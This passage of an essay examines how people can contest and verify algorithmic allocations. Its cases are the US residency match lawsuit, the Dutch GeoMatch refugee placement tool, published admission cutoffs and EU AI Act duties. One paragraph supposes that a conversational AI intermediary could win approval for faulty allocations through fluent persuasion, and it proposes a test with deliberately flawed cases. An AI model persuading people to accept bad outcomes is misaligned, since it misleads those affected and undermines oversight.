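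That gain is partly built in, because the program fills first choices before it considers anything else. The rule also resembles immediate acceptance, so some students may not have ranked their true favorite first. Many students objected that years of hard work no longer counted. Supporters answered that the old scores compared students from different medical schools unfairly. A lottery is easy to understand and hard to corrupt, but losers have good reason to accept the result only if the differences it ignores shouldn't matter.

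By 2002 the American residency match used a stable algorithm in which applicants propose, but three doctors still sued its organisers and a group of hospitals that year. In *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges*, they argued that the match held down pay, because doctors who must accept the hospital they match with cannot use competing offers to negotiate. In April 2004 Congress declared, in section 207 of the Pension Funding Equity Act, that running or joining a residency match does not break antitrust law, and barred courts from using the match as evidence of a breach. The Act did not exempt hospitals that agree among themselves to fix pay. The court dismissed the case that year. In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee reopened the question and asked the match's organisers for documents.

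The statute settled whether the match was legal but did not address the doctors' complaint. They objected to losing the chance to bargain, which no matching rule would restore.

### Dutch refugees and the officials who place them

COA, the Dutch agency that receives asylum seekers, is trying out GeoMatch, the tool that raised refugee employment in the Swiss trial. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied 35 documents that they and investigative journalists had obtained through freedom of information requests. A COA employee interviews each refugee about work, family and health. GeoMatch then suggests three of the country's 35 labour market regions, the employee may add up to three more, and a different official chooses among them.

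The refugee has no direct say in that choice. The employee cannot see how the tool weighed the facts, so cannot challenge or explain its suggestion. COA and the developers agreed to withhold the charts that would help, on the grounds that "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture". COA tells refugees on its website that a computer estimates their chances of work in each region, but says little about how and nothing about opting out.

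Suppose the tool recommends placing a nurse in a region with few hospitals because her age affected the prediction more than her experience. The employee who interviewed her doesn't know this, and the official who chose the region may never have met her. Two people handled her case, which would satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, but neither can justify the recommendation.

Alajak and colleagues also argue that GeoMatch is likely to discriminate, but their evidence for this is weaker. They rely on charts showing that age, marital status, country of origin and the date of placement influenced predictions much more than experience in particular industries. The charts do not show that anyone got a worse placement because of these factors. The researchers also find it telling that the charts include "male" but not "female", though a model needs only one variable to record a fact with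 two values. Michael Hotard, GeoMatch's director, says in RESET's *The First Location Is a Stumbling Block or a Stepping Stone* that his team always tests the predicted effects on different groups.

The developers projected that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. About 85 per cent of the projected savings would therefore remain without those predictors, which is a good argument for leaving them out. This helps Alajak and colleagues' case, though they instead take the gap as a sign that ethnic profiling is central to the tool's business strategy.

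The finding about contesting decisions is more secure, because it holds even if every prediction is accurate. But it comes only from official documents, without interviews with refugees or COA staff, so it shows what the procedure allows rather than how people experience it. COA intends to expand the system anyway, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*.

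### What people need in order to object

To challenge a decision, a person must know something that suggests it was unlawful or arbitrary, according to an article on the Dutch legal website Nederland Rechtsstaat. The nurse therefore needs the reasons for the decision, but she may have to bring a challenge before she can get them.

A reason also does little to make an allocation legitimate if the institution can invent the rule behind it afterwards. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) describe a Mississippi school district that refused a pupil's transfer under a policy it had never written down. The state's supreme court held in 2001 that a refusal on that basis would be arbitrary. Headquarters may have a good reason for sending officer C to Z, but C cannot tell it from an excuse unless the rule existed before the matching.

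Amsterdam did reasonably well on all of this. Parents knew the rule in advance and could see from the lottery numbers why their child had missed a place, and a judge heard the case. The school boards also set up an independent committee to hear questions and objections about the match, and its rules appear in OSVO's *Verzoekprocedure Onafhankelijke Commissie Matching*. These measures gave parents grounds to accept the outcome but didn't guarantee that they would, and many were furious.

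A person or office must also be answerable for the result, with the power to change it and the duty to defend it. The Italian judges put that duty on the public body, whatever software it used. With an AI intermediary, the human who hears an appeal would need to see everything the AI relied on and have time to disagree with it. Officers who complain that units never explained themselves would gain little from an AI's fluent explanations if they couldn't reach the person it spoke for.

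### Letting people check the result

People find a reason more convincing if they can check it. In the three-officer example, deferred acceptance with the units' rankings sends A to Y, B to X and C to Z. If headquarters secretly substituted its own preferred matching, B would know, because B ranks first at X and cannot lose it under the rule. If headquarters left B at X but swapped A and C, A would know, because A ranks first at Y. A or B could therefore detect any departure from the rule without help, if officers can see their own positions in the units' rankings.

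Large systems are harder to check. If Henk and Kees want to trade places, the program could have gone wrong, or this could be an ordinary result of deferred acceptance. They can't tell which without knowing about Piet. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), the economists Aram Grigoryan and Markus Möller study how easily participants can detect a departure from the promised rule, and find stark differences between well-known mechanisms.

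An institution can help by publishing a cutoff for each post, which is the lowest priority that won a place there. The economists Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan show that applicants can then verify their own results by comparing their priority with the cutoffs of the posts they preferred. To confirm that the institution used the promised procedure, applicants also need to submit their preferences in stages and see what happens at each stage. A laboratory experiment supported both measures.

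Publishing cutoffs suits schools better than regiments, because when a post takes only one officer, the cutoff is that officer's own priority and publishing it reveals their score to colleagues. Cutoffs also work only where priorities decide the result. A system based on a weighted sum has no cutoff, and neither does GeoMatch, because the best place for one refugee depends on who else is expected to arrive. To check the results of those systems, an independent auditor would have to rerun them with everyone's data.

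### Whether people trust algorithms more than officials

Experiments do not show a general preference for human or algorithmic evaluators. Alajak and colleagues cite research by Fumagalli and others (2022) in which workers often saw algorithms as fairer than human recruiters. In those experiments, online workers could pay to choose who evaluated them. Workers who had done well at a task tended to prefer the algorithm, and those who had done badly tended to prefer a human. Each group seems to have preferred the evaluator it expected to favour it, so these preferences are weak evidence of which one was fair.

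*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) compared divisions made by an algorithm with those a group reached through discussion. People judged the algorithm's divisions less fair on the whole, even though it was designed to meet mathematical standards of fairness. Discussion is practical for dividing chores among a few people, but not for assigning a thousand officers.

Conversational AI makes such ratings harder to interpret. A patient, fluent explanation might raise officers' satisfaction with a good allocation and a bad one by the same amount. An institution that judged its intermediary by satisfaction surveys would then reward it for persuasion. The institution could check for this by having the AI explain a few deliberately faulty allocations to volunteers. If the volunteers found these as acceptable as sound ones, the ratings would not be evidence of legitimacy.

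### What the EU AI Act will require

European law will soon require many institutions to provide some of these protections. The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to determine admission to education, assign people to schools and universities, select job applicants, influence promotions, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* also lists migration and asylum as high-risk areas. But the Act's entry on asylum covers the examination of applications, so it is unclear whether it applies to a tool like GeoMatch, which places people who already have permission to stay.

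High-risk systems must keep logs and allow humans to oversee and overrule them. Institutions that use these systems for decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the amendment passed, gave 2 August 2030 as their deadline.

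The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans. A program that runs deferred acceptance from a published priority order is therefore probably outside the Act, though a model that predicts the scores behind those priorities is probably covered. Systems used exclusively for military purposes are exempt, so officers A, B and C in a European army would probably have no right under the Act to learn why headquarters sent them where it did.
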